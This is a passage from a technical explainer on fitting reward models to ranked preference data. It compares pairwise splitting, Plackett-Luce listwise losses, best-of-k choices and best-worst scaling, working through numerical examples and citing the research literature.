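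Suppose the developer keeps only adjacent pairs. A is directly above B in 552 rankings and directly below B in 240, a ratio of only 2.30. The omitted rankings, in which C falls between A and B, favor A by 179 to 29, so leaving them out removes some of the strongest evidence for A. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the adjacent pairs puts A ahead of B by 0.76 and B ahead of C by 0.84, when both gaps should be 1. Collecting more rankings would make the developer more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

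The condition also rules out weighting pairs by how far apart they are in the ranking. For example, giving A over D three times the weight of A over B, because A and D are three places apart, violates the equal-weight rule. A developer can still give all of A's wins more weight than all of B's, which could help if labelers are less careful further down the list. Zhao and Xia show that weights may also depend on which two responses are being compared, as long as the weight is the same whichever one wins. In simulations with ten items, they gave more weight to pairs with similar estimated rewards and got more precise results than with equal weights.

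These proofs concern a fixed list of items that many people rank, whereas a reward model is usually trained on each set of responses once. The reasoning still applies if the reward model can represent the true rewards. With a consistent split, the average gradient with respect to each score is zero at the true rewards, so the average gradient with respect to the model's parameters is zero too.

### Incomplete rankings

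When a label leaves some responses unordered, using every pair it implies can give the wrong rewards. Suppose the 1,000 labelers above named only the worst of the three responses. Each label implies two pairs, because both of the other responses beat the worst. B is worst 245 times and A is worst 53 times, so A appears to beat B 4.6 times as often as it loses to B, instead of 2.72 times. The pairs leave out the cases where C is worst, and A's advantage over B is smallest in those cases.

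Khetan and Oh give an example with six items, a to f. The person ranks a first, e fifth and f last, and puts b above c, but doesn't say where d belongs among the middle three. This label implies 13 pairs. Only six meet the condition: a over each of the other five items, and e over f. The other seven, such as b over c, must be discarded because the order of b and d is unknown.

A top-$m$ ranking doesn't cause this problem, since each of the top $m$ responses beats everything below it. Best-worst labels meet the condition only for the best response's wins. Ties can create a similar problem. If a labeler ranks A first, ties B with C, and ranks D last, dropping the tie leaves B over D and C over D without any comparison of B and C. We can't tell from the theory how much harm this does, because it assumes the developer decides in advance which positions to leave unordered, while ties depend on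 the responses.

The alternative to discarding pairs is to add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every full ranking that fits the label. This uses all the information but can take a lot of computation. If a label says only which item came in $p$th place, Khetan and Oh put the number of terms at about $(p-1)!$, which is 2 for third place and 40,320 for ninth. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) proposes a compromise that compares groups of items instead of single items. It reports that using only single-item pairs takes much less computation but is significantly less accurate.

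### When the model of the labeler is wrong

Whether a split is consistent depends on the assumed model. Fewer splits are consistent if labelers' perceptions of quality vary according to a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model. Zhao and Xia prove that, for this and similar symmetric distributions, the only consistent method weights all pairs equally and uses the assumed distribution's formula for pair probabilities. Splitting into all pairs is therefore the safest choice for a developer who isn't sure which model is right.

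Real rankings may fit neither model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using the full Plackett-Luce fit to all the data as the reference. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs came closer to the reference than using only adjacent pairs. They did not expect even all pairs to match it exactly, because Plackett-Luce describes the sushi data poorly. When the model is wrong, splitting rankings into pairs and fitting them whole can give different answers, and neither is automatically better.

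### Comparing the ways to split

| Method | Pairs from A, B, C, D | Pairs from $k$ responses | Consistent under Plackett-Luce? | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | All 6 | $k(k-1)/2$ | Yes | Only the links between pairs |
| Adjacent pairs | A-B, B-C, C-D | $k-1$ | No | Wins over responses further down |
| Top against the rest | A-B, A-C, A-D | $k-1$ | Yes | The order of B, C and D |
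| Best against worst | A-D | 1 | No | Everything about B and C |
| Disjoint pairs | Two pairs chosen at random, such as A-C and B-D | $k/2$, rounded down | Yes | All other pairs |

When a ranking is split into adjacent pairs, the loss treats A over B and B over C as separate results and has no term for A over C. Adjacent pairs seem efficient because three of them are enough to reconstruct the whole order of four responses, but the loss doesn't do that reconstruction.

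Top against the rest is useful when the labeler named only the best response. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use it in an algorithm that searches for the best item by repeatedly asking for the winner of a small group. The win counts for any two items are about as reliable as counts from ordinary pairwise comparisons. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives the bound. Suppose A and B have $v$ wins in total from groups that contained both. The chance that A's share of those wins exceeds its true probability of beating B by $\eta$ or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$. For 1,000 wins and an error of 5 percentage points, that is 0.7%. The drawback is that groups won by another item add nothing to the count for A and B.

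A developer who has full rankings wastes data by using only the top choice from each. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated 100 rankings of ten items and found that using more positions from the top of each ranking improved the estimates.

Pairing only the best response with the worst exaggerates the differences between responses. In the three-response example, A is best and B worst in 179 rankings, and the reverse is true in 29. A therefore seems to lead B by 1.8 instead of 1. The method distorts gaps unevenly, since it makes B seem to lead C by only 1.2. However, it produces fewer wrong labels. Best-against-worst pairs of A and B favor A 86% of the time, compared with 73% for all pairs of A and B. A developer who only needs to know which response is better may accept the distorted gaps to get more accurate labels.

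Experiments with DPO, which trains a model on pairs without a reward model, give mixed support for choosing pairs that are far apart. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test on image generators that used a reward model to score four images for each prompt. Training on the pair with the largest score gap worked best, followed by training on all six pairs, then on the pair with the smallest gap. For language models, *AIR* (2025) reports that gaps of 2 or 3 points worked better than gaps of 1 point or of 4 and above. It attributes this to noise in pairs with small gaps and to overfitting on pairs with very large gaps, which make the task too easy. Both experiments used scores from AI models, so they don't show how well pairing the best output with the worst works with human rankings.

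Disjoint pairs use each response at most once. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach for testing whether two groups of people have different preferences. Under Plackett-Luce the pairs are independent, so ordinary error bars are correct. The developer must choose the pairs without looking at the ranking, since pairing first with second and third with fourth would bring back the problem with adjacent pairs. This approach uses less of the data: a ranking of nine gives only four disjoint pairs, whereas all 36 pairs are worth about 10.8 independent ones when the responses are equally good. For training a reward model, it makes more sense to use all the pairs and correct the error bars afterwards.

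## Modelling the whole ranking with Plackett-Luce

Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the links between the pairs. To keep them, a developer can train the reward model to maximize the probability of the whole ranking, which is usually defined by the Plackett-Luce model. Lambert cites Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early models whose training used a Plackett-Luce loss.

### From single picks to a full ranking

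At each pick, a response with reward $r$ has a chance equal to $e^r$ divided by the total of $e^r$ over the responses still available. This is the softmax formula, which language models also use to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities. If we number the responses in the order the labeler ranked them, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r_j}}$$

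The product stops at $k-1$ because only one response remains after that. In the running example, the rewards of 2, 1, 0 and -2 give weights of 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.135.

| Pick | Still available | Labeler picks | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 7.389 / 11.243 = 0.657 | 0.420 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 2.718 / 3.854 = 0.705 | 0.349 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 1 / 1.135 = 0.881 | 0.127 |
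| Whole ranking | | A, B, C, D | 0.408 | 0.896 |

With two responses there is only one pick, and the formula becomes $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

### Sorting by reward plus noise

Exactly the same Plackett-Luce probabilities arise if the labeler judges each response's quality once, as $r + g$, and sorts the responses from highest to lowest. Here $g$ is noise drawn independently for each response from a Gumbel distribution, with $P(g \le z) = \exp(-e^{-z})$.

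To see why, convert each noisy score to an arrival time $t = e^{-(r+g)}$, so that the highest score arrives first. The chance that a response has not arrived by time $s$ is

$$P(t > s) = P(g < -\log s - r) = \exp(-s\,e^{r})$$

This is an exponential waiting time with rate $e^r$. The chance that a given response arrives first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula for the first pick. Exponential waiting times also have no memory, so once A has arrived, the remaining waits for B, C and D have the same distributions as they did at the start. The second pick therefore follows the softmax formula for the three remaining responses, and so on down the list.

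So Plackett-Luce can hold even if the labeler doesn't pick responses one at a time. But the noise must have this shape and be independent across responses, and either condition can fail.

### The loss and its gradient

The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \Big( \log \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r_j} - r_i \Big)$$

In the example, the loss is $0.420 + 0.349 + 0.127 = 0.896$. A reward model that scored all four responses equally would have a loss of $\log 24 = 3.178$, because it would assign all 24 orders the same probability. If the reward model had the true rewards but the labeler gave the reverse order, the loss would be 8.14.

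Let $p_i(m)$ be the predicted probability that the labeler makes response $m$ the $i$th pick, given what is still available. The gradient for the response in position $m$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_m} = \sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,\,k-1)} p_i(m) \; - \; \mathbf{1}[m < k]$$

In words, add up the response's chances of winning each pick it took part in, then subtract 1 if it won one. The last-ranked response never wins a pick, so nothing is subtracted for it. At the true rewards, the ranking A, B, C, D gives:

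| Response | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Gradient | Training moves its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.657 | 1 | -0.343 | Up |
| B | 0.242 + 0.705 = 0.947 | 1 | -0.053 | Up slightly |
| C | 0.089 + 0.259 + 0.881 = 1.229 | 1 | 0.229 | Down |
| D | 0.012 + 0.035 + 0.119 = 0.166 | 0 | 0.166 | Down |

As with split pairs, C's score falls even though the order is already right. It falls here because C lost two picks that it had some chance of winning. Han and Xu show that, at the true rewards, a response's predicted wins equal its actual wins on average.

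The loss is quick to compute, but exact error bars are not. Han and Xu's variance formula for complete rankings involves a sum whose size grows with $k!$. They left out the full-ranking fit for horse races with up to 14 runners because the sum would have about 87 billion terms. Developers can avoid the formula by resampling whole rankings.

### Rankings do not fix an absolute scale

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Plackett-Luce loss, just as it doesn't change the loss for pairwise comparisons. Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies every numerator and every denominator by $e^{10}$, which cancels, so the loss stays at 0.896. Listwise models therefore learn only differences in reward, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) claims that, unlike pairwise models, they "learn absolute reward scale."

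The gradient shows the same thing. *PACER* (2026), a paper on finding causes in experimental data, gives a short proof that the Plackett-Luce gradients for one ranking always add up to zero, so no ranking can push all the scores up or down together. The sum of the gradients is the slope of the loss when every score moves by the same amount, and the loss doesn't change in that direction. In the table above, -0.343, -0.053, 0.229 and 0.166 add up to zero, apart from rounding.

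"Scale" could also mean the spread of the rewards. Doubling them to 4, 2, 0 and -4 lowers the loss from 0.896 to 0.290, so rankings contain information about spread. But pairwise comparisons also contain it, in how often labelers disagree.

A developer who trains on rankings must therefore still choose a zero point, and can't assume that a score of 3 means the same on one prompt as on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparing two responses' scores is meaningful only if training comparisons connect those responses, or at least similar ones. If a reward model is trained on rankings of poems and separate rankings of code, its scores give little basis for comparing a poem with a program.

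### What the whole ranking adds

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the full Plackett-Luce fit with splitting rankings into all pairs, the InstructGPT method. They assume a linear reward

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the prompt and response, and training learns only the weights $\theta$. This is like freezing a language model and training a new last layer. InstructGPT's training adjusted the features as well, but some recent work fits the assumption. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, fits a linear Plackett-Luce model to rankings, with features based on a written rubric.

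If labelers follow Plackett-Luce, both methods converge to the true weights. In the simplest case, when the data cover every direction in which the features can vary, the bounds after $n$ rankings of $k$ responses are

$$\text{whole ranking: } \; \lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{k^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_1^2\, n}} \qquad\quad \text{all pairs: } \; \lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}$$

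Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $C$ is a constant. The error measure gives more weight to features on which the compared responses differ more. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ shrink as the largest possible reward grows. If rewards lie between -1 and 1, $\gamma_1$ is 0.018 and $\gamma_2$ is 0.105, which further favors the split-pairs bound.

Going from four responses to nine multiplies the first bound by five and leaves the second unchanged. This doesn't show that fitting whole rankings is a bad idea, because the bounds are only upper limits and the actual error may be far lower. Zhu and colleagues consider their analysis of the whole-ranking fit loose because that fit is the maximum likelihood estimate. It is a classical result in statistics that no method of this general type has lower variance than maximum likelihood when the model is right and the sample is large.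 The second bound is also loose, since it doesn't account for the extra comparisons in a longer ranking.

They also derived the large-sample variances. For rankings split into pairs, the variance has the same $H^{-1}VH^{-1}$ form as the corrected error bars for pairs. For whole rankings, it is the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the theoretical minimum.

We can work out the size of the gain when all the responses have equal rewards. The variance with split pairs, divided by the variance with whole rankings, is

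$$\frac{4(k+1)(k - H_k)}{3k(k-1)}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

This ratio is 1 for pairs, 1.06 for rankings of four and 1.14 for rankings of nine. Splitting would therefore need about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to be as precise. Even for very long lists, it would need less than a third more rankings.

Zhu and colleagues checked the prediction with simulated rankings of four and of nine responses. They drew the features and the true weights at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500. Both methods' errors shrank with more rankings. The whole-ranking fit had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. They did not test the methods on human rankings or on reward models with billions of parameters in this simulation.

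Accurate average estimates also don't guarantee a good language model. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however much data there is. A response that rarely appears in the data can get a high score by luck, and ranking more responses per prompt doesn't remove this problem. They propose lowering the estimated reward of responses unlike those in the data, and they see the penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical version of this.

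### Near-duplicate responses

Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of picking A over B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ regardless of which other responses are shown. Economists call this core assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. Han and Xu note that assuming it for every pick, and building rankings from repeated picks, leads to exactly the Plackett-Luce formula.

The assumption fails when responses resemble each other. Suppose 73% of labelers prefer A to B, and the developer adds B′, which makes the same points as B in different words. Almost everyone who preferred A to B will also prefer A to B′, so A should still come first about 73% of the time. Plackett-Luce gives A only 58%, because it treats B and B′ as two separate chances to beat A. With three versions of B, A's share falls to 48%.

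A developer who fits the model to such data gets the wrong gap between A and B. Suppose labelers always rank B and B′ next to each other, in random order, and 73% of them put A on top. With unlimited data, fitting the whole rankings puts A ahead of B by 0.86 instead of 1. Fitting only the first choices gives a gap of 1.69, because B and B′ split the other 27%. Splitting the rankings into all pairs gives the correct gap of 1.

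Vote splitting can even reverse a preference. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes a test with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, whose style a large majority of annotators preferred. The learned reward was higher for the GPT-4 style when each training query contained two responses, but higher for the GPT-3.5 style when each contained four. Suppose, for example, that labelers choose the best of four answers, three informative and one concise, and 70% of them prefer informative answers. If those labelers split evenly, each informative answer wins about 23% of the time and the concise one wins 30%, so the concise one gets the highest score. Complete rankings prevent the reversal in this example, because the 70% also put their second and third choices above the concise answer.

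Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) describe an extreme case in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. Because disjoint pairs are independent under Plackett-Luce, a developer could show a labeler four copies of A and four copies of B in one list and get four independent verdicts on A against B. They use this to prove that longer lists reduce the number of queries a learning algorithm needs, but caution that the benefit may be an artifact of the model. Under the model, if A's score were 1 higher than B's, the four verdicts would all agree only 29% of the time. A real labeler would notice that the copies were identical and treat them alike.

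Sets of responses contain near-duplicates fairly often, since developers tend to sample all the responses from one model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes the formal requirement that adding copies of existing responses should not change the learned reward function. Splitting rankings into pairs meets this requirement in the example with B′, but it can fail when no set of rewards fits all the pairwise results. The estimates then depend on how often each pair appears in the data, and adding copies changes those frequencies.

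### Best first, worst first and tired labelers

Plackett-Luce builds a ranking from the top. A labeler might instead work from the bottom, picking the worst response, then the worst of the rest, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-r}$. In the running example, this labeler picks D as worst with probability 0.831, then C with probability 0.665, then B with probability 0.731. The ranking A, B, C, D then has probability 0.404, compared with 0.408 under Plackett-Luce.

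Those two numbers are close, but the models differ more in how often A comes first and D comes last. A comes first 66% of the time when labelers pick the best first and 70% when they pick the worst first. D comes last 87% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. The models differ because the Gumbel distribution is lopsided and produces large upward errors more often than large downward ones. Picking the worst first reverses this. The chance that one response beats another is the same in both models, so you can't tell from a dataset of separate pairwise comparisons which one is right.

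Plackett-Luce also assumes that labelers are equally careful with every pick. The next table shows how much the estimates change if labelers start from the worst response or get tired. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so A's lead over B and B's lead over C should both be 1. Each cell gives the estimates of these two leads, in that order, with unlimited data. The tired labeler picks the best response normally and then picks second place at random.

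| Labeler | Whole ranking | All pairs | First choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best first | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Picks the worst first | 1.00, 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.05, 1.52 |
| Tired after the first pick | 0.93, 0.21 | 0.93, 0.34 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Using all pairs is safer when the developer doesn't know which end labelers start from. When labelers tire, using only the first choice works best and fitting the whole ranking works worst, because the whole-ranking fit treats random picks as careful ones. A developer can also estimate a separate noise level for each position, as Hausman and Ruud proposed for consumer rankings, but that adds parameters and still requires some careful picks at each position.

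### Evidence against a single ordering

Plackett-Luce assumes that each response has one true reward and that all disagreement is noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared every pair from sets of 50 items and chose which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared each pair many times, with four prompts and in both display orders.

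The test checks a rule that holds in every model that adds independent noise from one fixed distribution to fixed scores. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher. The running example obeys this rule, since its rate for A over C is the highest of the three. Chawla and colleagues found that the language models' choices broke the rule by more than sampling error could explain in nearly every case, and the violations remained significant when they analysed each prompt and display order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

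They then fitted a mixture model in which a language model picks one of up to five orderings at random for each comparison and follows Bradley-Terry with that ordering's scores. The model also allows for occasional random answers. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into groups. The largest, with 59% of comparisons, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives instead of them. One set of scores fitted to everyone would describe neither group well.

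Multiple orderings don't fully explain the violations, however. In eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ordering, even though the test had found violations there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. The language models also chose between jokes, people, cities and isotopes, not between responses to a prompt. The results apply most directly to labeling by AI models and are weaker evidence about how humans rank responses.

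Complete rankings make mixed preferences easier to detect. Suppose half of labelers rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Labelers are then divided 50-50 on every pair, as if everyone had answered at random. But the full rankings contain only two of the six possible orders, a pattern that random answers would almost never produce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes how splitting rankings into pairs discards joint structure, and this pattern is an example.

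A single Plackett-Luce model would also miss this pattern, because it assigns only one score to each response. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models could capture it. *MoPLEx* (2026) uses such mixtures for training with several objectives and examines when the data can identify them. Identification can fail because two different mixtures can predict exactly the same rankings. With only two responses per set, for example, many different mixtures produce the same win rate.

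### When the efficiency gain survives

Fitting Plackett-Luce to the whole ranking reduces random error if the model is right, but adds a systematic error if it is wrong. More data shrinks only the random error, so the whole-ranking fit keeps its advantage only while the systematic error is small compared with the random error.

If splitting into pairs still gives the correct rewards, as it does for labelers who pick the worst first, the variance ratios above give a rough threshold for when the whole-ranking fit is more accurate overall. For rankings of four, its systematic error must be less than about a quarter of the standard error from splitting. For rankings of nine, the limit is about 35%. This condition is hard to meet. With 1,000 worst-first rankings of A, B and C, direct comparisons alone estimate the reward gap between B and C with a standard error of 0.07, while the whole-ranking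 fit has a systematic error of 0.10.

Reward models trained on real preferences usually see each response once, so their random error is much larger and the threshold is easier to meet. But the possible gain is only 6% to 14% of the rankings, and other aspects of training can easily matter more. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared both losses on simulated robot tasks, training on ten ranked clips at a time. The pairwise loss was more stable and did better on most tasks. On one task, the robot succeeded 79% of the time with the pairwise loss and 18% with Plackett-Luce. On another, it succeeded 78% of the time with the pairwise loss and nearly 100% with Plackett-Luce. A small change in statistical efficiency can't explain such large differences in both directions.

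A developer who has full rankings can check the model by fitting the rewards both ways. If Plackett-Luce is right, the two fits should differ only by random error, so a larger difference means that the model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because both fits can be wrong in the same way. For example, with the tired labeler in the table, both put A ahead of B by 0.93.

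## Best-of-k choices and best-worst scaling

Labelers can often pick the best and worst responses in a set even when they struggle to rank the ones in between. In best-of-k choices they pick only the best response, and in best-worst scaling they also pick the worst.

### Naming only the best

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on best-of-four choices with a softmax loss. If the labeler chose response $b$, the loss is

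$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{r_i}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce loss for the first pick only. In the running example, a label for A has a loss of 0.420 at the true rewards.

The losers' scores affect the loss only through the sum of their exponentials in the denominator, so swapping the scores of B and D leaves the loss at 0.420, even though D then scores above both C and B. Training on each label also lowers the losers' scores in proportion to their predicted chances of winning. The gradient is 0.242 for B, 0.089 for C and 0.012 for D, so B, the second-best response, is pushed down the most.

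Over many labels, wins by B, C and D balance these pushes. Of 1,000 labelers who follow Plackett-Luce, about 657 would pick A, 242 B, 89 C and 12 D, which is enough to recover the rewards. But only the 101 labelers who picked C or D provide evidence about which of those two is better. When each set gets a single label, the reward model can learn how to order the losers only from similar responses elsewhere in the data.

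Developers can also split each choice into three pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, turns 3,144 best-of-four choices from the Community Alignment dataset into 9,432 pairs. When the responses are equally good, training on such pairs is as precise as training with the softmax loss, although the three pairs contain only as much information as 1.5 independent comparisons.

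The results also depend on whether one counts pairs or whole sets. In those 9,432 pairs, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one 16.5% of the time and less agreeable 15.7% of the time. The chosen response was more agreeable than all three others in only 4.8% of the original sets, partly because most pairs tied on agreeableness.

### Adding the worst

Louviere's *Introduction and overview of the book* traces best-worst scaling to a 1987 experiment at the University of Alberta. Louviere wanted to know what researchers could learn by asking people for their bottom choice as well as their top one. Tulin Erdem, a doctoral student, tried the task and asked how it worked, but Louviere did not know. *Basic models* (Louviere, Flynn and Marley, 2015) credits the method to a 1990 paper by Louviere and Woodworth and a 1992 paper by Finn and Louviere. The 1992 paper used it to measure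 public concern about food safety.

The mathematics began earlier. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) describes a 1968 model by the psychologist Anthony Marley, in which a person builds a ranking through a series of best and worst choices. Marley and Louviere published a formal theory of best-worst scaling in 2005. Market researchers use the method widely and often call it MaxDiff.

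Naming A best and D worst among four items determines the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) makes the same point about sets of four tweets, which annotators judged for the strength of an emotion.

One best-worst answer about $k$ responses gives the order of $2k-3$ of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. That is all three pairs for three responses, five of six for four, seven of ten for five, and 15 of 36 for nine. This helps explain why researchers usually show four items at a time.

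The main argument for best-worst scaling, given in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013), is that people should judge the extremes of a set more reliably than its middle. The worst choice also provides evidence about weak options, which best-only choices seldom do. With 1,000 best-worst labels in the running example, about 985 would imply an order between C and D, compared with 101 for best-of-four choices.

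If a developer needs the order of the middle responses, Louviere and colleagues suggest asking the same questions again about the remaining items. With four responses, one more question comparing B and C completes the ranking.

### Counting scores and overlapping sets

The simplest way to score an item is to take the share of its appearances in which people named it best and subtract the share in which they named it worst. Scores run from -1 to 1. For 1,000 labelers who follow Plackett-Luce, the running example gives:

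| Response | True reward | Times best | Times worst | Counting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 657 | 2 | 0.655 |
| B | 1 | 242 | 21 | 0.221 |
| C | 0 | 89 | 109 | -0.020 |
| D | -2 | 12 | 868 | -0.856 |

The scores put the items in the right order, but their spacing differs from that of the rewards. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, but the gaps in score are 0.43 and 0.24. An item's score also depends on which items it is shown with, since a mediocre item shown only with bad ones would often be chosen as best.

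Researchers place each item in several overlapping sets, with different other items in each. For $N$ items, a common rule is to draw about $2N$ random sets of four, so that each item appears in about eight sets. For 3,207 items, that means 6,414 sets, while comparing every pair would take over five million questions.

For short lists, researchers can use a balanced incomplete block design, in which every item appears equally often and every pair of items appears together equally often. Louviere and colleagues showed 420 Sydney residents six weekend destinations in ten sets of three, so each destination appeared five times and appeared with each of the others twice. The scores correlated closely with the trips people reported taking ($R^2 = 0.86$), though across only six destinations.

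### A model of the joint choice

To estimate rewards instead of counting scores, a researcher needs a model of how people choose. The usual one treats each answer as a choice among all ordered pairs of a best and a worst item:

$$P(i \text{ best},\, j \text{ worst}) = \frac{e^{r_i - r_j}}{\sum_{m \neq n} e^{r_m - r_n}}$$

People are more likely to name two items as best and worst when the items differ more in value. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) describes the noise-free case, in which people choose the pair in the set with the largest difference in value.

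Four responses form 12 ordered pairs. In the running example, the model gives A best and D worst a probability of 0.569. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and its gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} = \big[P(i \text{ best}) - P(i \text{ worst})\big] - \big[\mathbf{1}(i \text{ best}) - \mathbf{1}(i \text{ worst})\big]$$

The first bracket is item $i$'s expected score under the model, and the second is its actual score. Training stops changing the rewards once the two match on average. Louviere and colleagues explain that this is why best-minus-worst counts contain all the information needed to fit the model. A researcher with a fixed list of items can often work from these counts in a spreadsheet.

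### Evidence on reliability and cost

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) provides the clearest test of the method against rating scales. The study measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases sound. For the ratings, 20 workers scored each term from -4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Both methods used $20N$ annotations for $N$ terms, counting each best-worst answer as one annotation.

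They then randomly split each method's annotations in half, computed scores from each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. This measure, split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. With $3N$ annotations per half, best-worst scaling was as reliable as ratings were with $10N$. The difference was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

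Workers were also inconsistent, giving a different score 37% of the time when they rated the same term twice. A comparison avoids this problem because the worker doesn't have to remember what a score of 2 means.

Equal numbers of annotations don't mean equal effort, however, because a best-worst question requires reading four items and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open how the effort compares. They also didn't test best-worst scaling against pairwise comparisons or full rankings, the alternatives that matter most for reward models.

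Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) used the method on longer text in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*. Each item was a pair of sentences, and annotators saw four pairs at a time and chose the most and least closely related. The project arranged 5,500 items into 11,000 sets, with each item in about eight sets, and collected about 22,000 answers from 389 people. Split-half reliability was 0.84. Annotators had only brief instructions and examples, so the method worked without a detailed definition of relatedness. The lower reliability is not evidence that longer text is harder to judge, because this project collected about four answers per item instead of 20. It also didn't compare the method with another format.

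Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, developed an iterated version for ordering large collections, modeled on the Quicksort algorithm:

1. A worker names the best and worst of four randomly chosen items.
2. Each later question shows the current best and worst with two new items. The answers sort the items into upper, middle and lower buckets.
3. The process repeats inside each bucket, so $k$ rounds produce $3^k$ ordered buckets.

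Three rounds on Amazon product reviews gave 27 buckets, and the average star rating rose steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest. Workers did better with two columns of buttons for best and worst than with a display where they dragged the reviews up and down.

Han and colleagues conclude that best-worst scaling takes too much work at large scale, since people must consider the whole collection again in every extra round. They cite an estimate that it takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. They recommend having people rate each item once with a slider, which gave similar results for product reviews. On 100 reviews with ten ratings each, the average slider rating correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings.

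That recommendation is less convincing for chatbot responses. Han and colleagues also collected slider ratings for 8,000 replies in short dialogues, and the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. They didn't collect best-worst labels for the dialogues, so their results don't show whether comparisons would have been more reliable.

### Why it is hard to use for reward models

Counting scores depend on items recurring across sets, but in reward modeling each response usually appears in only one set. If a labeler picks A as the best of four responses and D as the worst, A scores 1, D scores -1, and B and C score 0. To use the standard design for 20 responses to one prompt, a developer would need 40 sets of four, and labelers would have to read each response about eight times. The same reading time could cover many more prompts.

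Mixing prompts doesn't solve this problem, because it makes little sense to ask labelers whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt. Counting scores work better for comparing whole models, because the same model can appear in sets for many prompts.

A developer can instead skip the counts and train the reward model on each label directly. Treating the five implied pairs as ordinary comparisons gives an inconsistent estimator under Plackett-Luce, because only the three pairs won by the best response meet the condition from Khetan and Oh.

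Suppose labelers follow Plackett-Luce and give unlimited best-worst labels on the four responses in the running example. The estimated gaps in reward would be:

| Training method | A over B | B over C | C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gaps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All five pairs | 0.98 | 1.12 | 2.11 |
| Three pairs won by the best response | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint best-worst model | 0.94 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| Sum over matching rankings | 1 | 1 | 2 |

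Using all five pairs exaggerates B's lead over C because the labels don't compare the two when both are in the middle. B wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, but would win 73% if none were left out. The error is small in this example, but more data won't remove it.

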